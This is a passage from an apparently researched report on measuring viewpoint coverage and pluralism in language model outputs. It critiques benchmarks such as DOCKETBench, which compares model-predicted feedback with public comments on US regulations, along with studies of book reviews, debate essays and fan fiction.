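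The wording of the prompt also affected the score. When asked for a comprehensive answer that considered various perspectives, GPT-4o mini improved from 3.91 to 2.13 (lower is better). The model could evidently cover more viewpoints than it did by default, although the new answers may also have been longer.

Perplexity depends on words as well as opinions. An answer that denies any link between birth order and intelligence shares much of its vocabulary with the partial answer that affirms one, so it could make that partial answer easier to predict. Irrelevant text can also worsen a score. Llama 3 70B ended one answer by asking what the user thought about school uniforms, and although the annotators could ignore the question, it still affected the metric. An average also doesn't show which view is missing. For example, four perplexities of 3.5 have the same mean as three of 2 and one of 8.

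The reference set also has gaps. GPT-4o, with a manual check by the researchers, found that 3 to 9 percent of the answers from six models contained important views missing from the partial answers, and a model gets no credit for those views. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that official and academic websites favour mainstream positions and underrepresent marginalised and non-Western ones. Models with a style similar to GPT-4's may have an advantage, because GPT-4 wrote the partial answers.

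DebateQA's second metric, Dispute Awareness, does use a yes-or-no judge, which records whether an answer says that the question is debatable. One of the two judges in the main results, Qwen2 1.5B, agreed with human labels 74 percent of the time but scored only 0.53 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. For a yes-or-no judge, that means $t-f$ is only 0.06, so a true difference of 20 points between two models would appear as about 1 point. The other judge, Phi-3 medium, did much better, with a $t-f$ of 0.45.

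### How finely to divide opinions

Even a perfect matcher can't fix a badly divided reference set. Two of the three partial answers to DebateQA's birth-order question are almost the same opinion. One is that birth order has no meaningful effect on the "Big Five" personality traits, and the other is that it has no effect on four of those five. The remaining answer is that firstborns score higher on intelligence.

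An answer that only denies an effect on personality covers two of the three partial answers, for a coverage of 0.67. One that mentions only intelligence gets 0.33. If a researcher merges the two near-duplicate partial answers about personality, both answers get 0.50.

If an answer expresses $c$ of $n$ views, splitting one of those views into two that the answer also expresses raises coverage to $(c+1)/(n+1)$, while splitting a view it omits lowers coverage to $c/(n+1)$. For an answer that expresses three of five views, a single split can move the score from 0.60 to either 0.67 or 0.50.

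Automatic methods may split some views into more entries than others. If models mistake new wording for new opinions, as they often did in PERSPECTRA, a view that many people express in different ways is likely to become several entries. An unweighted score would then unintentionally favour popular views. Human editing may help. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, automatic lists had about 18 reference points per question, while lists that people had edited or written had about 14.

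Splitting an opinion too finely can also change its meaning. One commenter in the city-centre example wanted the city to improve the buses first and then close the centre. Splitting this comment into "improve the buses" and "close the centre" removes the condition, so an answer that supports immediate closure matches half of it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) makes a similar point about fact-checking, where very small claims lose the context a reader needs to understand them. The best size may also depend on the matcher. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that how a program splits claims affects how well other programs verify them, and that a split that helps one verifier doesn't always help another.

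### Splitting the same text twice

A model that splits the same text into claims again may also produce a different list. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by extracting claims from the same written reasoning three times. It measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared claims divided by the number of distinct claims across both. The average overlap was 0.89 in tests with Kimi-K2 Thinking and 0.79 with DeepSeek V3.2. For two lists of 25 claims, an overlap of 0.79 means that about three claims in each are missing from the other.

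Results were less stable for legal texts. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, with settings that should have made its output repeatable. It found 78 issues the first time and 83 the second, with 63 in common, for an F1 of 78.3 percent. Two human experts agreed with each other at 88.1 percent. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025), a model processed one interview transcript ten times at varying levels of randomness. A limitation the speaker mentioned appeared in only seven of the ten results.

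None of these texts were collections of public opinions, where the boundaries between items may be even less clear. An omission like the one in the interview would matter most for a view that only one person expressed, because the reference set would then lack that view entirely.

Researchers can keep comparisons fair by publishing one reference set and using it for every model, but the scores still depend on which version of the set they got. If they built several sets from the same comments and reported how much each model's coverage varied across them, readers could see whether a lead of a few points holds when the comments are split differently.

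## DOCKETBench: comparing model feedback with public comments on US regulations

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) builds its reference set from public comments on proposed US regulations. The commenters have more at stake than the Reddit users in PluralEval, who comment on a stranger's conflict and usually lose nothing if a model leaves out their view. Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it and respond to the significant points they raise. Comments can change the outcome. When the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace, a commenter wrote that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule capped its use at 36 days.

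Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) write in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* that agencies increasingly use language models to process public comments. If the models miss some groups' concerns, the agencies may miss them too.

DOCKET contains 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026. DOCKETBench, the benchmark drawn from it, uses 558 dockets. A docket is the file of proposals, comments and final rules for a particular rulemaking. These dockets contain 22,837 proposed provisions, 13,824 comments and 43,371 distinct claims. A provision is a single requirement, permission, prohibition, condition or exception, and a claim is roughly what this report calls an atomic opinion.

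### From a comment to a score

GPT-5 mini splits each proposed rule into provisions, and Llama 3.3 70B splits each comment into claims. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union objected to a Department of Homeland Security proposal to exempt a database about insider threats from parts of a privacy law. Llama extracted five claims from this comment, one of which was that the exemption could stop employees from seeing or correcting their records.

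A program first groups nearly identical comments, so each form letter counts only once. This matters a lot in DOCKET as a whole, where one campaign about national monuments sent about 98,000 copies of the same text.

The next step links each claim to the provisions it addresses. Two smaller models select likely pairs, and GPT-5 mini makes the final decision. At first, GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels in only 67 percent of 274 test cases, because it rejected claims that opposed the provision in question. Agreement rose to 96 percent after the prompt included an instruction to count opposing a provision as addressing it.

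The model under test receives a docket's provisions and lists the comments it predicts the public will submit. Spangher and colleagues describe the question as "how should this rule change?", but the task is a forecast. A model could therefore score badly because it predicts poorly who will comment, even if its own feedback on the rule would be broad.

For each of the model's claims, a program finds up to three human claims from the same docket that are closest to it in meaning. GPT-4o mini then labels each pair "same", "related", "different" or "opposing", and only "same" counts as a match. Spangher and colleagues calculate precision and recall for each docket, then average each measure across dockets, so a docket with three human claims counts as much as one with hundreds.

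The limit of three matches can lower recall because the researchers don't merge claims that make the same point. If ten commenters each ask for a longer deadline, the reference set contains ten claims. A model's feedback that includes this request once can match at most three of them, even though it covers the whole viewpoint.

### How reliable are the labels?

One annotator checked about ten outputs from each of 11 steps and agreed with 97 of the 102 they could judge. The annotator could see the model's label, which makes agreement more likely. In a blind check of 52 pairs of claims, human labels matched GPT-4o mini's 86.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.80.

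*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) also reports encouraging agreement between a model and human readers. The model matched comments to individual obligations in rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its kappa with the readers was 0.82 on 100 blind-coded pairs. But deciding whether a comment addresses an obligation is easier than deciding whether two claims make the same point.

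The 52 pairs are too few to measure small error rates. The sample was balanced across the four labels, so GPT-4o mini had rejected about 39 of the pairs as matches. If 5 percent of such rejections were wrong, the sample would contain only about two errors. At that error rate, though, a claim with three independent rejections would have a 14 percent chance ($1-0.95^3$) of having a match that the judge missed. A measured precision of 20 percent should then be about 31 percent.

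### Provisions, claims, frames and style

DOCKETBench measures precision and recall on four levels: provisions, claims, argument frames (such as an appeal to what a law was meant to achieve) and features of writing style (such as citing market trends). Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall, for a model without personas or other help.

| Model | Provisions | Claims | Frames | Style |
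|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58 / 92% | 20.5 / 27.0% | 71.6 / 47.1% | 64.8 / 58.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47 / 91% | 19.6 / 40.4% | 78.8 / 55.8% | 76.0 / 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 47 / 95% | 18.1 / 37.8% | 81.9 / 59.6% | 80.1 / 61.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 / 81% | 30.3 / 33.3% | 73.1 / 50.0% | 68.8 / 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 / 90% | 22.1 / 35.1% | 73.0 / 50.0% | 68.5 / 63.3% |

High recall for provisions is easy to achieve. People commented on 46 percent of the provisions in a typical docket, so a program that comments on every provision would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 46 percent. GPT-5 does only slightly better than such a program. The models spread their claims almost evenly across provisions, while people concentrate on a few they care about.

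This tendency also lowers claim precision. If GPT-5 spreads its claims evenly, about half of them concern provisions that nobody commented on, where a match is unlikely. Counting only the claims with a realistic chance of matching would then raise its precision from 18.1 percent to nearly 40 percent. Llama 3.3's higher claim precision may come mostly from commenting on the same provisions as people.

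Spangher and colleagues conclude that models can sound like real commenters without making the same points. That is plausible, but the gap between 18 to 30 percent for claims and 65 to 82 percent for frames and style partly reflects how the benchmark defines a match. The researchers merge similar human frames into about 25 groups per docket and compare each model frame with all of them. They don't merge claims, and they compare each model claim with only three human claims. Frames are also much more general than claims. Commenters can object to the cost of almost any rule, but a request to exempt plants with fewer than 50 employees fits very few.

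Comparing model feedback on one docket with public comments on another would show how much of the overlap is generic. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) tested GPT-4 this way. When the researchers replaced its feedback with feedback on another paper, the share of points that matched human reviews fell from 57.55 to 1.13 percent. In DOCKETBench, frames taken from the wrong docket would probably still match often.

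### Seven personas and many more claims

Spangher and colleagues then asked each model to write as seven kinds of commenter: a company or trade association, a labour union, an advocacy group, an expert organisation, a state or local government, a law firm and an individual. They pooled the seven lists before scoring them. The claim counts below are averages calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Claims per docket, plain → personas | Precision, plain → personas | Recall, plain → personas |
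|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26 → 99 | 20.5 → 21.0% | 27.0 → 53.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47 → 151 | 19.6 → 19.8% | 40.4 → 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 52 → 166 | 18.1 → 20.3% | 37.8 → 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 → 30 | 30.3 → 32.5% | 33.3 → 45.6% |

Personas raised recall by 12 to 27 points but barely changed precision. Spangher and colleagues attribute most of the recall gain to longer lists of claims. With personas, four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims, though one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, has no persona scores in the main results.

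Padding usually lowers precision, but here precision stayed about the same because the additional claims matched about as often as the original ones. For GPT-4o mini, an F1 calculated from the averages in the table rises from 0.23 to 0.30. Only the claim counts show the extra reading involved. The plain list has about 5 matching claims and 21 unmatched ones, while the pooled list has about 19 and 80, so an agency employee would have to read nearly four times as many unmatched claims to find the extra matches.

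More claims can also raise recall without adding a viewpoint. If several personas ask for a longer deadline in different words, each version may retrieve a different three of the ten human claims about the deadline, which raises recall even though the request is the same.

Pooling has a similar effect in peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared AI and human reviews of papers in *Nature* journals, one AI reviewer covered 26.9 percent of the points human reviewers made, and three together covered 46.3 percent. (Length also raises coverage in models trained for pluralism, as a later section describes.)

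A fairer test of personas would run the plain prompt seven times, pool the resulting lists and compare them with the pooled persona lists at the same number of claims. Spangher and colleagues tried fixed limits on the number of claims, and claim precision changed by less than 0.4 points. Models therefore probably don't score low on precision just because they write too much, but this result doesn't show how much recall the personas themselves add.

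Llama 3.3 70B is the exception. It wrote about half as many claims with personas, yet its recall rose by 12.3 points, so the number of claims can't explain the gain. Its plain lists may have contained more repetition, in which case the personas did help it cover different points.

Giving the models evidence from real comments in other dockets raised GPT-5's claim precision from 18.1 to 24.7 percent but lowered its recall from 37.8 to 28.6 percent. Spangher and colleagues take the gain in precision as a sign that models lack information more than instructions. The evidence seems to have made GPT-5 more selective rather than broadening its coverage.

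### Agreement with government, industry and labour

A separate measure concerns whose side the models take. It uses only pairs that GPT-4o mini labelled "same" or "opposing":

$$\text{Agreement}=\frac{\text{same}}{\text{same}+\text{opposing}}$$

If a model's claims make the same point as 30 union claims and the opposite point to 20 others, its agreement with labour is 0.60. Spangher and colleagues treat a law firm's comment as coming from the client it represents. "Government" means public bodies that submit comments, such as state agencies, rather than the agency proposing the rule.

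| | Government | Industry | Labour | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Human commenters | too few pairs | 0.77 | too few pairs | 0.75 |

All five models agreed with labour less than with government or industry. Government's lead over industry is less certain. GPT-4o mini's 95 percent confidence interval for government, 0.57 to 0.78, includes its score for industry.

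The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of each group's claims, which makes the overlap sound much larger than it is. Only 21 to 33 percent of the models' claims had a "same" or "opposing" match. A score of 0.68 means the model's and the group's claims agreed in 68 percent of the relevant pairs, but the model could still have missed most of what the group said.

The "opposing" label is also unreliable. When four other models judged a sample of pairs, they confirmed only 18 to 33 percent of GPT-4o mini's "opposing" labels and mostly changed the rest to "related". A model with 60 "same" pairs and 40 "opposing" ones would have an agreement score of 0.60, but if only 10 of the 40 were really opposing and the other 30 were related, the score should be 0.86. Two other judges that labelled all the pairs also found less agreement with labour but ranked the models differently, so the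 labour gap is more credible than the exact scores.

About half the gap comes from what unions write about. Three quarters of labour's claims in the benchmark concern safety, compared with 14 percent of other groups' claims, and models agreed less with safety arguments in general. Adjusting for the mix of arguments raises agreement with labour from 0.44 to 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the other groups.

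Other commenters may disagree with unions too. In the same dockets, people agreed with labour in 67 percent of pairs, but there were only six pairs. Spangher and colleagues also used another judge to compare human claims from different dockets of the same agency. These claims agreed with labour 14 percent of the time and with other groups 23 to 36 percent of the time. In the main text, the researchers write that models disagree with labour even more than people do, but in the appendix they conclude that models are no more opposed to labour than other commenters are. The evidence fits the appendix better, though six pairs can't settle the question. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more labour pairs from the same dockets.

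Low agreement isn't necessarily bad for pluralism, because a list that gave both sides of every dispute would score 0.50 on agreement while doing what Overton pluralism requires. For 18 percent of the human claims with a "same" or "opposing" match, a single list from the model contained both an agreeing claim and an opposing one. Spangher and colleagues call this hedging, but the prompt asked what different members of the public would say.

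Unlike agreement, measured coverage was nearly equal across groups. If a model covered all groups equally well, each group's share of the matched claims would equal its share of the claims in those dockets. Across ten runs, the actual shares were 0.97 to 1.04 times the expected ones. This rules out a large bias in coverage against labour, although random matching errors could hide a small one.

An earlier version of this calculation was badly misleading because it pooled matches from all dockets. Pooling made labour appear to get two to four times its fair share even if matches were random within each docket. Models write about the same number of claims for every docket, so a human claim in a small docket is more likely to be matched, and many union claims are in small dockets. The comparison has to be made within dockets to avoid this.

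The personas changed which side a model took more than they changed its coverage. GPT-5's claims agreed with labour 76 percent of the time when it wrote as a government and 51 percent when it wrote as an individual. But claims written as a particular group were hardly more likely to match that group's real claims than those of other groups, so the models' steerable pluralism was mostly limited to stance.

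### Few outright objections

Spangher and colleagues labelled each claim by the agency action requested and the kind of argument used. GPT-5 mini rarely produced claims rejecting a proposal.

| | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Change the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
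| Argue from personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

An agency that relied on this list would see many suggested adjustments and little sign that people wanted it to abandon the rule. Measuring topic coverage can't reveal this problem, because a claim that the deadline should be longer and a claim that there should be no deadline are about the same provision.

The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for concrete points about particular requirements and thresholds, which encourages proposed edits. It also told the model to consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts, but didn't mention unions. These percentages come only from GPT-5 mini with the plain prompt, so other models or prompts may produce more opposition.

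### Claims that nobody made

Across runs, 55 to 63 percent of the models' claims were on a similar topic to a human comment but made a point that no commenter had made. Another 8 to 17 percent were not close to any human claim. Some of these claims may be irrelevant or based on a misreading of the rule. Others may be sound objections that commenters missed, especially since half the provisions that attracted comments got no more than two.

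Peer review has the same ambiguity. In the *Nature* study, 26 percent of AI reviewers' points matched no human point. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) notes that such points may be insights that people missed, errors by the AI or errors by the human reviewers. DOCKETBench's precision measures resemblance to the public record, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the human comments are correct.

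Spangher and colleagues also don't report a human baseline for claim precision, which would show how often one commenter's claims match those of the others in the docket. In the 2023 peer-review study, 30.85 percent of GPT-4's points matched those of an individual reviewer, and the overlap between two human reviewers was similar. If commenters on regulations also overlap this little, a precision of 20 percent would be much weaker evidence of poor model performance.

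Experts could judge a sample of unmatched claims to find out how many are useful. Comparing the claims with the final rules would take less work, but it is only a partial check. Fan and Yao found that most of the revisions in the EPA rules they studied were to obligations that no commenter had addressed, so agencies often change text for reasons that don't appear in the comments. DOCKET links proposed provisions to final ones, which would let researchers see whether a model's unmatched claims anticipated some of those changes. An agency may ignore a good suggestion, so a claim that fails this test may still be useful.

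### Whose comments, which models and which rules

Public comments are a poor sample of public opinion. The notice-and-comment process has long favoured well-resourced participants with specialised knowledge, as Arsenault and Kreps (2026) explain in *Whose voice counts?*. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* describes research that examined more than 260,000 comments about financial rules and found that wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and to have their concerns addressed.

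DOCKETBench can reproduce this imbalance. Individuals wrote about 7.7 million of the 8.27 million comments with usable text in DOCKET, while unions wrote about 5,500. But recall counts claims rather than people, so a company whose lawyers make 30 separate points has 30 times as much influence on the score as a resident who makes one. A form letter from thousands of residents counts as a single comment. Anyone using the benchmark to measure Overton pluralism should therefore also check coverage within each group.

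About 29 percent of the comments from the main government website are missing because they had no usable text. Often their content was in an attachment. Fan and Yao found that 56.8 percent of EPA comments consisted only of attachments, a format many organisations use. DOCKET has usable text for 92 percent of its EPA comments, but the share missing is much larger for some other agencies.

The five models are also behind the current frontier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Spangher and colleagues published their results two months later, and they ran the GPT-5 models with low reasoning effort. Newer models may predict comments better, though part of any improvement could come from training on these public dockets.

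DOCKETBench covers only US federal rules with 5 to 100 provisions and at least three matched claims. It leaves out agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose separately collected comments the researchers haven't yet matched to provisions. It also excludes state and local rules, so it couldn't test a model on a dispute like the one over the car-free city centre.

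## Book reviews, debate essays and fan fiction: coverage across many answers

Researchers can measure coverage in a single answer or across many answers, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. DOCKETBench's recall rose when its researchers pooled the lists from seven personas, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads only one answer.

In the earlier example of the car-free city centre, the five views are held by 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the commenters. Suppose 100 residents each ask the same model the question and read one answer. Three invented models respond as follows.

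| Model | Its 100 answers | Coverage of one answer | Pooled coverage | Divergence from the commenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Each gives A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Varied | Each gives one view, in the commenters' proportions | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repetitive | 96 give only A, and B, C, D and E appear once each | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A single reader sees only one of the 100 answers, so the coverage of that one answer matters. The broad model is the best of the three for this purpose, even though it has the lowest pooled coverage. For a society of readers, pooled coverage matters too, because readers can tell each other about the views they have read. Nobody learns about D or E from the broad model, so its users can't pass them on. Users of the varied model can tell each other about all five views, although each has read only one.

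The repetitive model has the same pooled coverage as the varied one, but 96 of its 100 readers get the same view. Researchers can tell the two models apart by comparing the share of answers that express each view, often with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance used in GlobalOpinionQA, so it also compares each set of shares with the average of the two. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

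For the repetitive model and the commenters, the average shares are 0.68 for A, 0.155 for B and 0.055 for each of the others. The commenters' shares diverge from this average by 0.238 and the model's by 0.364, and the mean of those two figures is 0.30. (The broad model gives three views per answer, so its shares are shares of all mentions.)

Pooled coverage also depends on how many answers a researcher collects. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of giving view E, the chance of seeing E at least once is about 10 percent in ten answers and 95 percent in 300. One participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of people who write prompts for a living or for research, therefore had two helpers run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviours. But *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each additional sample added fewer new valid answers, and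 that no model ever produced many of the valid ones.

A pool of answers from several models can be narrow because each model repeats itself or because different models give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore calculate diversity within each model, between the models' average answers, and across all the answers together.

### Aspects and perspectives in book reviews

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) measured both pooled coverage and proportions. It used reviews of 100 popular books from Goodreads, a website where readers rate and review books. The reviews date from 2017 or earlier, so chatbots can't have written them.

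For each book, the researchers built a reference set from 1,000 reviews and held back another 500. A program split the reviews into sentences and converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. It then grouped nearby sentences into "aspects". One aspect might be complaints about how long the author takes to write a book.

Majer and colleagues then count how many sentences in each review fall under each aspect, and sort the reviews of a book into five groups with similar profiles, which they call perspectives. A review with six sentences on the romance and one on the ending will probably fall into a different group from a review that criticises the prose throughout.

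Five models each wrote 100 reviews per book with a plain prompt and another 100 with personas. An aspect or perspective counts as covered if it appears at least once in a set of 100 reviews.

| | Aspects, plain | Aspects, personas | Perspectives, plain | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
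| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 33.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% | 75.6% | 43.4% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3% | 69.1% | 38.4% | 44.4% |
| Held-out human reviews | | | 97.6% | 97.6% |

With personas, Gemini's reviews mentioned almost every aspect that people mention. The proportions of aspects also moved closer to those in human reviews, with the divergence falling from 0.22 to 0.12. But the reviews combined the aspects in so few ways that they typically reached fewer than two of the five perspectives. Majer and colleagues conclude that the variety of aspects is "merely performative".

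Part of the gap may come from how the perspectives were built. The formal definition uses the share of a review's sentences on each aspect, but the program uses the raw count. A three-sentence review and a thirty-sentence review with the same balance of topics then look very different, so the five groups may partly reflect review length. People's reviews range from a line to an essay, while a model's 100 answers to the same prompt probably vary much less in length. Rerunning the analysis with shares would show how much of the gap remains. Sample size may also matter, if the human figure uses all 500 held-out reviews and each model's figure uses only 100.

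The missing perspectives also seem to be uncommon. At this level, the average divergence between models and people was at most 0.087. If the perspectives a model missed accounted for a quarter of the human reviews, the divergence would be at least 0.096, even with the logarithm base that gives the smaller figure. A test of proportions would therefore barely penalise these omissions, while a test of Overton pluralism would count each one in full.

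A set of answers can cover an aspect without covering all the opinions about it, because one aspect can contain both praise and doubt. One aspect included both "Read this book before you die" and a reader's puzzlement that the book was on so many lists. Star ratings capture some of this difference. On a subset of ten books, people gave 3.52 stars on average and GPT-4.1 mini gave 4.07 with the plain prompt. Personas lowered the model's average to 3.48, close to people's, but its ratings still had a standard deviation of 0.70, compared with 1.30 for people, so it matched the average reader better than the enthusiastic and disappointed ones.

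### Main arguments in debate essays

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, used units closer to opinions. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in *The New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in *Boston Review*, a political and literary magazine. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 then wrote essays on the same questions.

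A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced each essay to its main argument and compared every pair of arguments within a debate. It labelled each pair "equivalent", "strong overlap", "weak overlap" or "different", and the first two labels counted as a match. On 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93 percent of the time about whether the arguments matched.

An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculate how many arguments would be unique in samples of equal size. Take an argument that has $d$ matches in a group of $n$ arguments. In a random sample of $m$ arguments that includes it, the chance that it is unique is

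$$p=\binom{n-1-d}{m-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{m-1}$$

The group's score is the average of $p$ over all its arguments. Suppose nine people write about a question and three of them make the same argument. In a sample of five that includes a given one of these three, the chance that the other two are both absent is $\binom{6}{4}/\binom{8}{4}=15/70$, or 0.21. An argument that nobody else makes contributes 1.

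| Essays | Unique main arguments, people | Unique main arguments, models |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 195 debates | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| *Boston Review*, 61 forums | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| *Boston Review*, six most recent forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |

One debate question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, and the others made different points, for example that standards of hygiene depend on culture.

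The six recent forums, from May 2025 to February 2026, help check whether the models were repeating debates from their training data. All six are more recent than Gemini's training data, but at most two are clearly more recent than GPT's and one more recent than Claude's. The makers of the other two models don't publish their training cutoff dates. The gap is still large on these forums, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of it.

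The comparison understates the models' variety relative to the human writers'. Each model wrote several essays per debate, but Kim and colleagues kept only one representative argument from each model, while counting every human writer separately. Suppose all five models make argument A in 60 percent of their essays and the same four other arguments in 10 percent each. Their representative arguments are all A, so none is unique. But if a researcher drew one essay at random from each model, about 28 percent of the arguments would be unique on average. The 3.4 percent therefore reflects how much the models' representative arguments overlap and leaves out the variety within each model. Editors had also invited the human writers, presumably in part because they would disagree, so a random group of people might repeat each other more.

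The researchers then asked each model to write as many essays as there were human writers, all in one reply, and to vary the arguments as widely as possible. Between 45 percent (GPT) and 82 percent (Gemini) of a model's arguments were now unique within its own set, compared with 62 percent for people. Coverage improved much less. A typical model produced only 50 to 55 percent of the distinct human arguments in the *New York Times* debates, and 53.8 percent in the six recent forums. Gemini's arguments were more varied than people's, but it still missed almost half of the human arguments. Many of the new arguments from Gemini and the other models matched nothing in the human essays.

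Pooling all five models raised coverage to 73.9 percent. The pool contained 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people made and 67.8 percent of those that only one person made. Someone who asks five models for as many different essays as possible will therefore find nearly every common position, but a single essay from one model will probably make the argument that the other models make most often too.

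Supporting arguments showed a similar pattern. In 16 debates where people and models defended the same main argument, 41.0 percent of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. Part of the cause may be that developers use automatic evaluators in training. All six evaluators of this kind that Kim and colleagues tested tended to prefer essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones.

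### Fan fiction and a map without labels

Yang and colleagues, whose rope example illustrated coverage and precision earlier, represent each human response as a point in space instead of sorting responses into opinions. They then check whether any of the model's responses falls near that point.

They first convert all the responses into embeddings and keep only the dimensions that account for at least 90 percent of the variation among the human reference responses. For each human response, they measure the distance to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. The median of these distances becomes the radius $\varepsilon$, and two responses match if they are no further apart than that. With human responses $H$ and model responses $M$:

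$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\left|\{h\in H:\min_{m\in M}\lVert h-m\rVert\le\varepsilon\}\right|}{|H|}$$

Precision is the share of model responses that lie within $\varepsilon$ of at least one human response. The coverage formula counts responses rather than views, which in effect makes it a form of weighted coverage. If 300 people suggest using a rope as a swing, that idea counts about 300 times.

The researchers applied the method to 2,000 uses for a rope, 500 lists of ten unrelated words, and 2,000 pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words each. For each task, they compared the reference responses with the same number of responses from a model and from other people. They tested five open models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words.

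| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated words | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Fan fiction | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The models' average precision ranged from 0.917 to 0.985 across the three tasks and two temperatures, meaning that almost everything they wrote resembled something a person had written. But their answers clustered in the same parts of the human range. They fell furthest short on the 30 percent of human responses that were furthest from the centre. The best model for each task covered 27 percent of these responses for rope uses, 15 percent for word lists and 26 percent for fan fiction, while other people covered 62 to 67 percent.

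Even when Yang and colleagues combined the output of all five models at both temperatures, which gave ten times as many responses as the human sample, they got only 79 to 89 percent of the human sample's coverage. When they kept the total number of responses fixed, the mixture covered slightly more than the best single model on word lists and less on the other two tasks. All five models are small and fairly old, so the gaps may be a different size for current models.

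This method can find variation that nobody thought to list, which suits fiction, where there is no obvious set of "views". But it can't name what is missing. A test with a reference set can show that an answer left out the demand for better buses, for example. This method only produces a set of points that the answers didn't cover, and a researcher has to read the texts and guess what they have in common.

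Yang and colleagues did this for fan fiction with the model that had the highest coverage. Known Harry Potter characters appeared in 89 percent of the passages it covered and 60 percent of those it missed. Characters from outside the series appeared in 10 percent of the covered passages and 19 percent of the missed ones. The missed passages also contained more sentence fragments. Some of the gap may exist because the human authors were writing for a fan community, while the models were writing complete stories on request. This kind of analysis can also find only the features that researchers decide to check.

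Without labels, researchers also can't easily decide which gaps matter. Overton pluralism requires coverage only of reasonable views, but an uncovered point could be a neglected opinion, an odd phrasing of a common one or an off-topic remark. Researchers must identify unreasonable views and duplicates before they can exclude the former or merge the latter.

Texts with close embeddings don't always have the same content. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of texts. They found a person's suggested use for a rope clearly similar to the nearest model response in 77 percent of the cases the method counted as covered, and in 23 percent of those it didn't. For fan fiction, only 32 percent of the covered passages clearly shared an event with the nearest model story. Opinions could be harder still, because an embedding may place opposing answers close together when they share a topic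 and nearly all their words, as in "the centre should close to cars" and "the centre should stay open to cars". Yang and colleagues suggest extending their method to free-text surveys, but they would first need to check that it separates opposing answers.

### Comparisons without human answers

*Narrowing the Horizon* also labels the content of answers, but does not compare them with a human reference. It compares eight families of open models before and after post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each model answered each of 64 wordings of a question about solutions to climate change 50 times, and the researchers sorted the solutions mentioned in the answers into 48 topics.

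The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for smaller models without post-training. If the smaller models mentioned it in 10 percent of answers, for example, the large models would mention it in about 83 percent, or roughly eight times as often. The large post-trained models mentioned social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less often, although the newer commercial models in the study mentioned nuclear energy much more often.

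The topics have names, so a reader can see which ones post-training removed. But a model without post-training is a poor substitute for the public, so the comparison can't show whether that model's topics covered the range of human views or whether a lost topic was worth keeping. The prompts also typically asked for the best or most promising solution in one sentence, so a topic may disappear because it is no longer the model's first choice, even if a longer answer would still include it.

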